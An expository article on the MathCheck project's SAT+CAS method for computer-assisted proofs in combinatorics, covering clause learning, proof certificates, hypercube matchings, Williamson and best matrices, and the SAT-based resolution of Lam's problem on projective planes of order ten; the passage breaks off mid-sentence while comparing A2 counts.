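# MathCheck and the SAT+CAS method: computer proofs of mathematical conjectures with checkable certificates

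## What is MathCheck, and how do a SAT solver and a computer algebra system work together in it?

MathCheck is research software for settling questions in combinatorics, the mathematics of finite arrangements such as graphs, grids of plus and minus ones, and patterns of points and lines. Given a conjecture, it either finds a counterexample or proves that none exists up to a certain size. It combines two kinds of program that developed largely separately. A SAT solver decides whether some choice of true/false values makes a logical formula true. A computer algebra system (CAS), such as Maple or SageMath, does exact or numerical mathematics, including factoring polynomials, computing Fourier transforms, and finding the symmetries of a graph. The developers call the combination SAT+CAS.

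Vijay Ganesh, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and Curtis Bright of the University of Waterloo lead the project, which has members at five universities in Canada and the United States. It started in 2015 according to the MathCheck website, but in 2014 according to Ganesh's curriculum vitae and *The SAT+CAS Method for Combinatorial Search with Applications to Best Matrices* (Bright, Đoković and colleagues, 2019). Ganesh published the first paper in 2015 with Edward Zulkoski and Krzysztof Czarnecki. Bright joined for MathCheck2, which he, Ganesh and colleagues presented in 2016. That version shifted the focus from graphs to matrices.

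Erika Ábrahám of RWTH Aachen University independently proposed bringing the two fields together in a conference talk in July 2015. *Building Bridges between Symbolic Computation and Satisfiability Checking* (Ábrahám, 2015) dealt with formulas about arithmetic rather than with combinatorial objects. *Applying Computer Algebra Systems with SAT Solvers to the Williamson Conjecture* (2018) credits Jovanović and de Moura with an earlier use of algebraic techniques inside a SAT-like search, in 2012.

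MathCheck is a family of programs, released as open source under the MIT licence. The original version joined the SAT solver Glucose to SageMath, and its users wrote graph conjectures in a small language of predicates. The researchers wrote a new script to generate the formulas for each later problem, and they moved to MapleSAT, a solver from Ganesh's group. The term "CAS" is used loosely, because often no full algebra system runs during the search. For the matrix problems, custom C++ code and FFTW, a library for Fourier transforms, do the mathematics faster.

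### Clause learning and certificates

The input to a SAT solver is a list of clauses, all of which must hold. A clause is an "or" of variables and negated variables, and the translation of a mathematical problem into clauses is its encoding. Satisfiability was the first problem that theorists proved NP-complete, which means that nobody has a method that is fast on every formula, and most expect that none exists. Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues (2023), in *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, contrast this worst-case hardness with the wide range of problems that solvers now handle in practice. Much of the improvement came from clause learning, a technique of the 1990s. Four clauses are enough to show it:

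- a or b
- a or not b
- not a or b
- not a or not b

Suppose the solver first guesses that a is false. The clause "a or b" then forces b to be true, while "a or not b" forces b to be false. This contradiction follows from the guess, so a must be true, and the solver adds the clause "a" to its list. With a true, "not a or b" forces b to be true and "not a or not b" forces it to be false. This second contradiction doesn't depend on a guess, so the formula has no solution.

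The learned clause saves almost no work in an example this small. But in a formula with millions of variables, a contradiction may involve only a handful of them, and the clause that records it rules out the same combination of values in the rest of the search.

If the clauses have a solution, it is easy to check by substituting the values into each clause. If they have none, the certificate is the list of learned clauses, in order, ending with the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. In the example, this list has two lines, "a" and the empty clause. A separate program, the proof checker, starts from the four original clauses and checks each line in turn. To check "a", it assumes that a is false, follows the forced values, reaches the contradiction over b, and accepts "a" as a new clause. It can then accept the empty clause without assuming anything, because the clauses it now has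 force a contradiction by themselves. The checker can be far simpler than the solver because it makes no guesses and doesn't need the solver's elaborate rules about what to try next. If a bug in the solver produces a clause that does not follow, the check fails at that line.

The standard file format for such certificates is DRAT. Besides learned clauses, it records deletions, which reduce the memory the checker needs. It also allows certain steps that do not follow from the earlier clauses but cannot make a solvable formula unsolvable. The files can be very large. Bright, Kotsireas and Ganesh (2019) report in *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* that the certificate for the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, a question about splitting the whole numbers into two classes, exceeded 200 terabytes and took about four years of processor time to check. The certificate for the fifth Schur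 number, a related puzzle, was two petabytes and took 36 years of processor time to check.

*Machine-Assisted Proofs ICM 2018 Panel* (Davenport, Poonen and colleagues, 2018) records a discussion in which the number theorist Bjorn Poonen asked what a referee should do about a computation that takes too many resources to run twice, or one that depends on proprietary software nobody can inspect. A certificate lets the referee rely on a small checking program instead of the large, heavily tuned program that produced the result, although the checking can still take a lot of computation, as the Schur figures show.

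### What each program lacks

Translating a problem into clauses can hide the fact that makes it easy. The standard example is putting n pigeons into n − 1 holes, one to a hole. Counting shows that this is impossible, but the obvious encoding contains no counting, and clause-learning solvers need an infeasible amount of time on it once n is large. Other properties are awkward to write as clauses. A Hamiltonian cycle, a closed route through a graph that visits every vertex exactly once, can be encoded in many ways. Zulkoski, Bright and colleagues report in *Combining SAT Solvers with Computer Algebra Systems to Verify Combinatorial Conjectures* that one group of researchers compared 416 of them. A Fourier transform is even more awkward to encode because it involves sums of complex numbers.

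An algebra system has ready-made routines for both, but it lacks a good general search. A Maple program can go through candidates and test them, but it has no equivalent of clause learning, so it will keep running into the same dead ends. Because the search spaces in these problems grow exponentially, this repetition usually makes the search infeasible.

### The loop between solver and algebra code

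MathCheck divides the work accordingly. The researchers encode the conditions that clauses express well and leave the remaining condition to algebra code. The solver searches as usual until it has set enough variables to determine a candidate object, or a self-contained part of one. It then passes the values to the algebra code, which tests the condition. If the candidate fails, the code returns a blocking clause, which excludes it from the rest of the search. Suppose the failure depended only on x being true, y false and z true. The blocking clause is "not x or y or not z", so at least one of the three values has to change. The solver treats this clause like one it had learned itself, backs up, and continues. The search ends when a candidate passes every test or when no assignment satisfies all the clauses, including the added ones.

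Shorter blocking clauses help more because they rule out more assignments. A clause with 10 variables rules out 1 in 1,024 of all possible assignments, while one with 40 rules out only 1 in 2⁴⁰. It is therefore better to test partial assignments early and to include as few variables as possible in each clause. The original graph version called SageMath only on complete assignments, whereas the later matrix searches test as soon as one matrix is known.

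MathCheck's design descends from DPLL(T), the standard architecture for solvers that handle richer theories than plain logic. In DPLL(T), a SAT solver deals with the "and", "or" and "not" of a formula, and a theory solver (the T) checks whether the statements chosen as true, about integers for instance, are consistent with one another. MathCheck replaces the theory solver with a computer algebra system, a design Bright and colleagues write as DPLL(CAS). A theory solver is meant to decide every question in its theory, while MathCheck's algebra code need only answer one question about one family of formulas. MathCheck is therefore closer to a programmatic SAT solver, which lets users add their own code, and its first version adapted its interface from one such solver, Lynx. The drawback is that each new problem needs new test code, and a mistake in that code can block a genuine solution.

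### Splitting the problem

The graph problems were small enough for a single run of the solver, but every later problem had to be split. The usual technique, cube-and-conquer, dates from 2011. It starts with a "lookahead" solver, which is slow but good at judging which variables would simplify the formula most. This solver assigns true or false to a few of those variables in every possible combination. Each combination, such as "x true, y false", is a cube. Clause-learning solvers then work through the cubes, on many processors if available. If the cubes cover all the possibilities and none contains a solution, the original formula has none. Bright and colleagues found that splitting saved time even on one processor, with the time spent on the split included. Ganesh, Bright and others have since built a cube-and-conquer solver, AlphaMapleSAT, which is listed in MapleSAT's *Publications/Presentations*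 under January 2024. It chooses its cubes by Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs.

MathCheck's matrix searches split the problem differently, using clauses that describe a mathematical property of the object sought. Algebra code then removes whole subproblems before a SAT solver starts on them. It discards those that a theorem shows have no solution, and keeps only one of any group that are isomorphic, meaning the same up to relabelling, like graphs that differ only in the names of their vertices. For example, in the search for "best matrices" of order 57 (sets of four 57-by-57 matrices of plus and minus ones that satisfy a particular equation), dividing the problem produced 91,190 subproblems, and removing equivalent ones left 15,178, about a sixth. Dividing took about 20 minutes and solving about 162 hours of processor time, which 200 processor cores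 completed in under an hour.

However, discarded subproblems aren't recorded in any solver's certificate, so a reader who wants to check a nonexistence proof of this kind must also check whether discarding them was sound.

### The first application: matchings in hypercubes

The vertices of the hypercube of order d are the strings of d zeros and ones, and an edge joins two strings that differ in exactly one place. Order three is the ordinary cube, with 8 vertices and 12 edges; order five has 32 vertices and 80 edges. A matching is a set of edges no two of which share a vertex. In 1993 Frank Ruskey and Carla Savage asked whether every matching in a hypercube is contained in a Hamiltonian cycle. Before MathCheck, mathematicians knew the answer was yes up to order four.

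Zulkoski and colleagues used the SAT solver to look for a counterexample in the hypercube of order five. Each edge has a variable that is true if the edge is in the matching, and each vertex has one that is true if the matching covers it. For every two edges that meet, a clause "not e or not f" forbids using both, which makes 320 clauses. To narrow the search, the researchers considered only maximal matchings, those with no room for another edge, because a cycle that runs through a matching also runs through every smaller matching inside it. One clause per edge enforces this by requiring the matching to cover at least one end of the edge. Jiří Fink had already proved that perfect matchings, which cover every vertex, always extend to such a cycle, so any counterexample must miss a vertex. Since all vertices of a hypercube are equivalent by symmetry, the researchers could fix 00000 as the missing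 one.

SageMath checks whether a matching extends to a Hamiltonian cycle by solving a travelling salesman problem. Edges in the matching have weight 1 and all others have weight 2. A round trip through the 32 vertices uses 32 edges, so its total weight is 64 minus the number of matching edges on it. A matching with m edges therefore extends exactly when the minimum total weight is 64 − m. If it does extend, the matching is not a counterexample, and MathCheck builds the blocking clause from the trip. Every matching made up of the trip's 32 edges also extends, so the clause excludes all of them at once by requiring at least one of the cube's other 48 edges.

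The order-three hypercube is small enough to work through by hand. Only two maximal matchings miss the vertex 000. One consists of the edges 001–011, 010–110 and 100–101, and the shortest trip has length 16 − 3 = 13, along the cycle 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100 and back. Four edges lie off this cycle: 000–010, 001–101, 011–111 and 100–110. The blocking clause requires a matching to contain at least one of them. The other maximal matching (001–101, 010–011, 100–110) satisfies this clause, so the solver would propose it next, and a second cycle would block it too. But this matching is the first one with the first and last digits of each vertex exchanged. Applying the same exchange to the first cycle gives a second valid blocking clause, so the search ends after one test. The order-five hypercube has 3,840 such symmetries, and adding symmetric clauses made MathCheck about ten times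 faster on its graph problems.

The solver ran out of candidates, which proved the conjecture for order five. Lü and Wu (2026) note in *On the Complexity of Extending Prescribed Linear Forests to Hamiltonian Cycles* that Wang and Zhao later proved the same case. The general conjecture was still open in November 2026. The closest general result is in *Matchings in hypercubes extend to long cycles*, where Fink and Mütze (2024) proved that every matching extends to a cycle through at least two thirds of the vertices.

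MathCheck also verified Norine's conjecture in order six. The conjecture is that if one colours a hypercube's edges red and blue so that opposite edges always have different colours, a path of a single colour joins some pair of opposite vertices. The algebra system was not needed for this result, since Frankston and Scheinerman (2024), in *Proving Norine's Conjecture holds for n=7 via SAT solvers*, settled order six with the SAT solver Glucose alone in 1 hour and 35 minutes. They also settled order seven. Kirchweger, Peitl and Szeider (2025), in *From the Finite to the Infinite*, reached order eight with a better encoding and cube-and-conquer. Wu and Yang (2026), in *A Chain-Level Borsuk–Ulam Obstruction Proof of Norine's Antipodal-Coloring Conjecture*, proved the conjecture in every order, using an idea first generated with the help of the AI model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. Djaljapayan (2026),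 in *Antipodal paths*, has since given a short elementary proof.

MathCheck produced a two-part certificate for each of its two hypercube results. The first part is a list of learned clauses in the DRUP format, a simpler predecessor of DRAT, which shows that the original clauses and the blocking clauses together have no solution. A proof checker can replay this list, but it takes the blocking clauses as given. The second part lists the blocking clauses and records which variable stands for which edge. For the matching problem, the blocking clauses are easy to verify without SageMath, because a few lines of code can check that the edges absent from a clause form a single cycle through all 32 vertices. Clauses that rest on a Fourier transform or a symmetry calculation take more work to verify. MathCheck's developers nevertheless claim that, in general, certificates let an outsider trust only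 the encoding, the clauses from the algebra code and a proof checker, and not the programs that did the searching. That claim has to hold for their work on Williamson matrices, projective planes and Kochen–Specker sets.

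## How did MathCheck find and rule out Williamson matrices?

A Hadamard matrix is a square array of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Its order, the number of rows, must be 1, 2 or a multiple of four. The Hadamard conjecture, still open, is that one exists for every multiple of four. Engineers use these matrices in error-correcting codes, and statisticians use them in estimation. In 1944 the mathematician John Williamson showed how to assemble one of order 4n from four smaller matrices A, B, C and D of order n, also with entries 1 and −1, that satisfy

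A² + B² + C² + D² = 4nI,

where I is the identity matrix. Each of the four must be symmetric. Each must also be circulant, so that every row is the one above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. Four matrices that meet these conditions form a set of Williamson matrices.

The construction makes the search far smaller. A Hadamard matrix of order 92 has 8,464 entries, but the construction builds it from four symmetric circulant blocks of order 23. The first row determines a circulant matrix, and symmetry determines about half of that row, so only 48 entries have to be chosen. Baumert, Golomb and Hall published four such blocks in 1962, when 92 was the smallest order for which the classical methods could not produce a Hadamard matrix.

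The Williamson conjecture is that a set of Williamson matrices exists in every order n. If it held for odd n alone, the Hadamard conjecture would follow. Dragomir Đoković refuted it in 1993 with an exhaustive search that found no set of order 35. In 2008 Holzmann, Kharaghani and Tayfeh-Rezaie finished searching the odd orders up to 59 and found no sets of order 47, 53 or 59 either.

*Applying Computer Algebra Systems with SAT Solvers to the Williamson Conjecture* recounts that Đoković repeated several older searches and found them incomplete. These were Sawade's enumeration of orders 25 and 27 (1977) and those of orders 33 and 39 by Koukouvinos and Kounias (1988 and 1990). Readers could not tell from the published lists that a set of matrices was missing.

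### The Fourier test

Checking the matrix equation directly requires all four matrices. The Fourier transform gives a test that works on one row at a time. It turns a row x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁ into n numbers, one for each frequency s from 0 to n − 1:

X(s) = Σ xₖ e^(2πiks/n), summed over k from 0 to n − 1.

The squared size |X(s)|² is the row's power spectral density at s. The numbers X(s) are the eigenvalues of the row's circulant matrix, and all circulant matrices of the same order share their eigenvectors. The matrix equation therefore reduces to n equations between numbers, one for each frequency, which require the four densities to sum to 4n. Since densities are never negative, a row whose density exceeds 4n at any frequency cannot belong to any Williamson set. Two or three rows cannot belong to the same set if their densities sum to more than 4n at any frequency.

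In order 5 the limit is 20. Changing all the signs in a row leaves its densities alone, so four rows stand for all eight symmetric ones:

| First row | Frequency 0 | Frequencies 1 and 4 | Frequencies 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1, 1) | 1 | 10.47 | 1.53 |
| (1, −1, 1, 1, −1) | 1 | 1.53 | 10.47 |

The all-ones row fails at frequency 0, where the density is the square of the row's sum, because 5² = 25 exceeds 20. If true stands for 1 and false for −1, the clause that blocks this row is "not a₀ or not a₁ or not a₂". It needs only three variables because the last two entries repeat a₂ and a₁. The other rows pass. For two copies of (−1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and one each of the last two rows, the densities add up to 9 + 9 + 1 + 1 = 20 at frequency 0 and 4 + 4 + 10.47 + 1.53 = 20 at the other frequencies, so these four rows form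 a Williamson set and yield a Hadamard matrix of order 20.

This is the only set of order 5, apart from changes of sign and rearrangements of the four rows. A row of five odd numbers has an odd sum, and 9 + 9 + 1 + 1 is the only way to write 20 as four odd squares. A set must therefore use (−1, 1, 1, 1, 1) twice and take its other two rows from the bottom of the table. Those two rows must differ, because using the same one twice contributes 20.94 at one of the frequencies, which exceeds the required total of 20.

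### Dividing the search

In larger orders the search begins the same way. Maple lists the ways of writing 4n as a sum of four squares; for order 70 there are five. Custom code then generates every symmetric row and discards those that fail the Fourier test or whose sum appears in none of the decompositions. Except in small orders, trying every combination of four surviving rows would still take too long.

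Compression, which Đoković and Ilias Kotsireas introduced for problems of this kind, reduces the number of combinations. If n is even, the code adds each entry in the first half of a row to the entry n/2 places later, so (1, −1, 1, 1, 1, −1) becomes (2, 0, 0). The short row has the same densities as the long one at every second frequency, so the densities of four compressed rows must also sum to 4n. Many rows compress to the same short row, which leaves fewer candidates to combine. The code pairs compressed candidates for A with those for B, does the same for C and D, sorts the two lists of pairs, and scans them for pairs that fit together. At order 64, one list had more than 26.6 billion entries for a single choice of row sums.

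Every match becomes a subproblem for the SAT solver, which searches for four rows of 1s and −1s with the given compressions. When the order is an odd multiple of three, the code adds entries in groups of three instead of pairs. The researchers ran this method on all orders up to 70 divisible by 2 or 3.

### The test inside the solver

Compressed rows are easy to encode as clauses. A 2 in a compressed row means both original entries are true, and a 0 means they differ, which takes two clauses to express. Williamson proved that for odd orders, if all four rows start with 1, their entries in any other position multiply to −1. Eight clauses express this for each position.

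The Fourier test is a function separate from the clauses, and the solver calls it whenever it has set every entry of a row. If several rows are complete, the function searches for the smallest group that breaks the limit, which keeps the blocking clause short. Computing the densities took about 20% of the solver's running time.

According to Bright and colleagues, the first version expressed the whole problem in clauses, with circuits for the arithmetic, and reached order 30. The next version split the problem and gave the parts to an ordinary solver. It reached order 35, which was enough to confirm Đoković's counterexample. Moving the Fourier test into the solver made order 70 feasible. At order 50, even with the later, better splitting, the solver needed 53 hours with clauses alone, compared with about a minute with the test.

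In the even orders, however, the solver accounted for little of the running time. Order 70 took 958 hours in total, of which the solver used eight; matching compressed rows was the bottleneck. The solver took a larger share of the time in the odd orders, because there are more ways to recover three entries from their sum than two. Order 69 took about 8,160 hours, nearly all of it spent solving 600,338 subproblems.

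### Results up to late 2026

MathCheck found more than 100,000 new sets of Williamson matrices, with at least one in every even order up to 70. Order 64 has 69,960 sets that are not equivalent to one another, while no odd order yet searched has more than ten. The researchers then proposed the even Williamson conjecture, that sets exist in every even order. A proof would show that Hadamard matrices exist in every order divisible by eight, a case of the Hadamard conjecture that is still open.

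It had been an open question whether sets of Williamson matrices exist in order 70. In 1970 Richard Turyn had shown how to turn a set of odd order n into sets of order 2n, 4n, 8n and 16n, but his method can't produce one of order 70 because order 35 has no sets. MathCheck found 98 sets of order 70. Its developers also say they showed that 35 is the smallest counterexample, odd or even, by constructing sets in every lower order. Part of this was already known, because Turyn's method had covered all the even orders below 35 except 32.

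Bright, Kotsireas and Ganesh (2019) later proved in *New Infinite Families of Perfect Quaternion Sequences and Williamson Sequences* that the doubling can be repeated indefinitely. Williamson matrices therefore exist in every order that is a power of two, which helps explain why they are so plentiful in orders such as 64. The first even order that neither the theorem nor the search covers is 94, which is twice 47.

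The search of order 63 produced two sets. One came from a known construction, and the other was the first new set in an odd order for over ten years. Kharaghani, Mohammadian and colleagues (2026) report in *A Search for Hadamard Matrices of Near-Williamson Type* that orders 65 and 67 still have no known example. They dropped the requirement that the matrix A be symmetric and found such "near-Williamson" matrices in every odd order up to 69, including 73,630 inequivalent sets in order 35. They conjecture that these matrices exist in every odd order, which would imply the Hadamard conjecture. Bennett, Bright and colleagues (2026), in *Quaternionic Perfect Sequences and Hadamard Matrices*, allowed all four circulant matrices to be non-symmetric and enumerated the resulting sets up to order 21, beyond the previous limit of 13.

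### Best matrices and other relatives

In a set of best matrices, D is symmetric but A, B and C are skew, meaning their diagonal entries are 1 and entries in mirror-image positions across the diagonal have opposite signs. The equation becomes AAᵀ + BBᵀ + CCᵀ + DDᵀ = 4nI, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. In the first row of a skew circulant matrix, the entries after the leading 1 sum to 0, so A, B and C each have row sum 1 and the square of D's row sum must be 4n − 3. This is possible only if n has the form r² + r + 1, as 43 and 57 do.

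The previous record for best matrices was order 43. For order 57, where the first row of D must sum to −15, Bright and colleagues compressed the rows to length 19. That left 2,748 candidates for A, 24,674 each for B and C, and 7,999 for D. Matching these and removing equivalent combinations produced the 15,178 subproblems already mentioned. They yielded three sets of best matrices, all new. The next order, 73, is prime, so its rows can't be usefully compressed. *Curriculum Vitæ of Curtis Bright* lists no later paper on best matrices up to early 2026.

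MathCheck also searched for good matrices, which are sets of one skew and three symmetric matrices. It found new sets in orders 27 and 57 but none in orders 51, 63 or 69. Complex Golay pairs are pairs of polynomials with coefficients ±1 and ±i whose squared absolute values have a constant sum on the unit circle. MathCheck was the first to independently confirm an enumeration of these pairs up to length 28, which Frank Fiedler had published without code.

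### Which problems suit the method

*Applying Computer Algebra Systems with SAT Solvers to the Williamson Conjecture* gives advice based on the researchers' experience with these matrices. The objects being searched for should translate directly into true/false values, as 1 and −1 do. It should be possible to use mathematical knowledge to split the search into a reasonable number of parts of similar difficulty. Fixing a few arbitrary variables tends to produce some very easy parts and some very hard ones, so extra processors help little. The solver should also have something to learn as it runs, and there should be an efficient way to give it mathematical facts it would not discover itself.

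Their last condition is that the search space be messy. If it has enough structure for a direct algorithm, that algorithm will probably do better. Near-Williamson matrices may be an example. Once A and B are known, Kharaghani and colleagues can work out from remainders modulo 4 whether each entry of D equals the corresponding entry of C or its negative. A small system of linear equations then leaves very few possibilities for C, often just one. Their specialised program covered all odd orders up to 47 in about ten core-years without a SAT solver.

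### Checking a matrix and checking a count

Anyone can check a Williamson set without knowing how it was found. For each shift, the check multiplies every entry of a first row by the entry that many places further on and adds the products. The totals for the four rows must sum to zero at every shift except 0. In the order-5 example, the totals are 1, 1, 1 and −3 for a shift of one place, and 1, 1, −3 and 1 for a shift of two. The calculation uses only whole numbers, so it involves no rounding.

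In August 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a Hadamard matrix of order 668 on X. Alpöge did not explain the method, beyond remarking that the matrix came from a weekend's work with two other people and the AI model Claude. *Constructing Hadamard matrices* (Cook, 2026) notes that 668 had been the smallest order without a known example. Alpöge also announced matrices for all the other missing orders up to 2,000. *New Hadamard matrices* (Nechita, 2026) describes checking the claim with about 20 lines of code, on a phone, while queuing in a shop.

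The claims that order 35 has no sets and that order 70 has exactly 98 cannot be tested this way. They depend on the code having correctly handled every row it generated, every pair it discarded and every clause it added. If a bug removed a genuine candidate, the error would not be visible in the output.

Rounding was one possible source of such a bug, because the Fourier library FFTW works with approximate decimals. The researchers therefore rejected a row only if its density exceeded 4n by more than a margin larger than the library's error, such as 0.01. This should keep every genuine set, and the whole-number check removes any false set that might occasionally get through.

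This precaution is sensible but is not a certificate, and Bright and colleagues report none for the clauses that came from the Fourier test in either the Williamson or the best-matrix searches. MathCheck's list of results uses the word "certificate" for later work on projective planes and Ramsey numbers, but describes the Williamson results only as "verified" or "enumerated". For order 35, the project published its scripts and the solver's input files, so others can repeat the run. Certifying a Fourier clause would not be hard in principle. The certificate would list the rows and the frequency, and a checker would recompute the densities at that frequency with guaranteed error bounds. Certifying that the matching step had lost nothing among billions of pairs would take more work.

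Without certificates, the evidence that a search was complete is its agreement with separate searches. This evidence is good for order 35, where Đoković, Holzmann's group and MathCheck all found no Williamson matrices. MathCheck's counts also match those of Holzmann's group for every odd multiple of three up to 57, and the near-Williamson database independently confirms which odd orders up to 47 have good matrices. But for even orders above 18, the only complete enumerations the MathCheck researchers cite are their own.

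## Why prove again that no projective plane of order ten exists?

A projective plane is a set of points and lines in which any two lines meet in exactly one point and any two points lie on exactly one line. The smallest, the Fano plane, has seven points and seven lines. If its points are the digits 1 to 7, the lines can be the triples 124, 235, 346, 457, 156, 267 and 137, because every pair of digits occurs in exactly one triple. A plane has order n if each line contains n + 1 points, so the Fano plane has order two. Each point lies on n + 1 lines, and each of those lines has n further points, so the plane has n² + n + 1 points. It has the same number of lines. A plane of order ten would have 111 points and 111 lines, with 11 points on every line.

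In 1906 Oswald Veblen and W. H. Bussey constructed planes of every order that is a prime or a power of a prime, which covers 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9. In 1949 Bruck and Ryser proved that if n leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 on division by four and is not the sum of two squares, no plane of order n exists. This excludes order six. Ten also leaves a remainder of 2, but 10 = 1² + 3², so the theorem does not apply, and ten became the smallest undecided order. Mathematicians call the question of whether a plane of order ten exists Lam's problem, after Clement Lam. According to Bright's August 2026 talk *Can We Trust the Machine?*, the wider conjecture that every order is a prime power is still open.

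Lam, Larry Thiel and Stanley Swiercz finished the last of the searches showing that no projective plane of order ten exists, and published their work in 1989. Lam called the finding "only an experimental result". Dominique Roy repeated the work for a master's thesis in 2011, using about four years of processor time on desktop computers, and reached the same answer. Both searches used special-purpose programs tuned for speed, and neither left a certificate, so readers had to trust that the programs were correct and had run to the end. Readers can't inspect the programs now, because the code and data no longer exist.

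### From a plane to a code

An incidence matrix represents a plane, with a row for each line, a column for each point, and a 1 wherever the point lies on the line. The argument about order ten relies on adding rows modulo 2. In the Fano plane, adding the rows for lines 124 and 235 gives 1345, because point 2 is on both lines and 1 + 1 = 0. The vectors formed by such sums make up an error-correcting code. Each vector is called a codeword, and its weight is the number of 1s in it. The Fano plane has 16 codewords: one of weight 0, seven of weight 3, seven of weight 4 and one of weight 7.

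Mathematicians could work out a good deal about the code of a plane of order ten without having the plane. Edward Assmus and H. F. Mattson showed in 1970 that three numbers determine how many codewords there are of every weight. If wₖ is the number of codewords of weight k, then

w₁₉ = 141w₁₂ − 27w₁₅ + 7w₁₆ + 24,675.

A plane with no codewords of weight 12, 15 or 16 would therefore have 24,675 codewords of weight 19, so showing that none of these four weights can occur proves that the plane doesn't exist.

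Carter, in a 1974 doctoral thesis, and Marshall Hall shortened the list. A codeword of weight 19 arises from one of weight 12 or 16, or belongs to a third kind that they called primitive. They proved that if the plane's code has no codewords of weight 15 or 16, it must have a primitive one of weight 19. Excluding weight 15, weight 16 and the primitive codewords of weight 19 is therefore enough to rule out the plane. The weight 12 search, which took 183 days on a VAX computer in 1983, isn't needed, although Bright, Cheung and colleagues (2020) reran it with certificates too in *Nonexistence Certificates for Ovals in a Projective Plane of Order Ten*.

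### Weights 15 and 16

Three papers from the MathCheck project cover the three necessary cases. Each assumes that a codeword of the given weight exists, fills in the matrix entries that this assumption forces, and uses a SAT solver to try to complete the rest.

| Codewords | Original searches | MathCheck's solving time | Certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 15 | 3 hours on a General Electric mainframe (1973) | 6.3 minutes | 439 MB |
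| Weight 16 | 140 hours on supercomputers (1974), 2,000 hours on a VAX (1986) | about 30 hours | about 1 TB |
| Primitive, weight 19 | about 27 months on a VAX and 3 months on a Cray-1A (1989) | about 24 months of processor time | 110 TiB |

The encoding is much the same throughout. For any two rows and any two columns, the four entries where they cross cannot all be 1, since two lines would then share two points. A clause of four negated variables expresses this. The requirement that two columns both have a 1 in at least one common row is awkward to write as clauses in general. But if one column is already known, a single clause can require the other to have a 1 in at least one of the rows where the known column does.

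For weight 15, *A Nonexistence Certificate for Projective Planes of Order Ten* (Bright, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) uses only 51 rows and 75 columns of the matrix, with 750 unknown entries. They also tried using symmetry. The solver found 42,496 ways of filling the first six rows that contain unknown entries, and Maple's symmetry calculations reduced these to 1,021 that are distinct up to symmetry. Blocking the other 41,475 with one clause each cut the solving time to 13 seconds and the certificate to about 35 MB. The smaller certificate takes those clauses as given, so the larger one, made without them, is the better choice for a sceptical reader.

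The weight 16 case has ten possible starting configurations, which Carter had worked out by hand. *Unsatisfiability Proofs for Weight 16 Codewords in Lam's Problem* (Bright, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) settles seven of them with one certificate each. The other three are so symmetric that the researchers split them into 1,019 subproblems. Each subproblem has its own certificate, but the claim that together they cover every case rests on symmetry calculations that have no certificate.

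### Weight 19: the starting blocks

A primitive codeword of weight 19 picks out 19 of the 111 points. Six lines contain five of these points, 37 lines contain three, and the remaining 68 contain one. These numbers fit the rule that any two points lie on exactly one line, because the lines contain 6 × 10 + 37 × 3 = 171 pairs of these points, the total number of pairs among 19 points.

Placing the 19 points in the first columns divides the matrix into five blocks. A1 is the top six rows of those 19 columns, and A2, with 37 rows, and A3, with 68, are below it. A4 is to the right of A1, and A5 is the remaining block of 105 rows and 92 columns. Each choice of A1 determines A3 and A4 up to relabelling. Lam's group therefore listed the possible A1s, extended each to every possible A2, and tried to fill in A5. Bright, Cheung and colleagues (2021), in *A SAT-based Resolution of Lam's Problem*, followed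 the same three steps with SAT solvers.

The solver found 3,366 ways of filling A1, which reduce to 66 up to isomorphism. Lam's group had found the same 66 in 1985. Of these, 15 have no A2, five would imply a codeword of weight 16, and a hand argument eliminates one more, leaving 45.

### Recording the cases already seen

The 66 starting blocks together have more than 56 million A2s, most of which are isomorphic copies of one another. Bright and colleagues removed the copies while the solver was running. The top row of A1 has its five 1s in the first five columns. The points these columns represent already share a line, so no row of A2 can contain two of them. Putting the rows in order therefore fixes the first five columns of A2. Rows that are identical in those columns form a level. In the first of the 66 cases, the 37 rows of A2 fall into six levels, of 1, 3, 7, 7, 7 and 12 rows.

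The solver fills in one level at a time. After each level, the program passes the partial matrix to Traces, a graph-symmetry library by Brendan McKay and Adolfo Piperno. Traces rearranges the rows and columns into a canonical form, which is the same for all isomorphic matrices. If the form is new, the program records it. Otherwise it adds a blocking clause that makes the solver abandon the duplicate. This took about 25 minutes and left 650,370 A2s, of which 639,075 belong to the 45 remaining cases.

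Bright and colleagues proved that the method keeps exactly one A2 from each group of isomorphic ones if the program removes copies only at the end of a level. Their proof rearranges one matrix into another and then sorts the rows again. Sorting doesn't disturb finished levels, but it could disturb a partly filled one, so the proof would fail if the program removed copies after every row.

A reader can check the removal without trusting Traces. Each blocked matrix comes with the rearrangement that Traces found, and a checker only has to apply it and compare the result with the recorded matrices. Suppose the program had recorded the matrix with rows 110 and 001 and blocked the one with rows 100 and 011. Swapping the two rows of the blocked matrix and then exchanging its first and last columns produces the recorded one. If Traces failed to recognise a copy, the solver would only have an extra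 case to rule out.

That kind of mistake would still inflate the count of A2s, so the researchers tested for it. They applied every symmetry of each A1 to every recorded A2 and found that no recorded A2 turned into another. The procedure also regenerated all 56,157,420 A2s, including copies. When they blocked all of these in the original formulas, the solver found no others. This second check doesn't use the theorem about levels, but the solving took about 150 times as long. The certificates for the A2 step total about 7 GB.

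### Weight 19: trying to complete the plane

For each of the 639,075 A2s, Bright and colleagues generated a formula encoding the conditions for filling in the rest of the matrix. Using all 92 columns of A5 made the formulas too large, so they kept only some of the columns, mostly those for points on the first six lines. Dropping columns only removes conditions, so if a formula has no solution, its A2 cannot be completed to a plane. Any solution needs further checking because it may violate the omitted conditions.

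An initial simplification eliminated 166,408 formulas in about 400 hours of processor time. A lookahead solver then spent about 1,200 hours splitting the rest into more than 312 million cubes, which MapleSAT took about 15,000 hours to solve. Running on 30 machines with 32 cores each, that last stage finished in about 16 hours. About 3% of the formulas had solutions. MapleSAT found 24,882 partial matrices, and restoring more of the columns eliminated all of them in about six minutes. Checking the 110 TiB of certificates took about 33,000 hours, roughly twice as long as producing them.

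### Where the searches disagree

MathCheck's total of 639,075 A2s is 549 lower than the 639,624 that Lam's group reported. The small difference conceals larger ones. The counts agree in 37 of the 45 cases and differ in eight:
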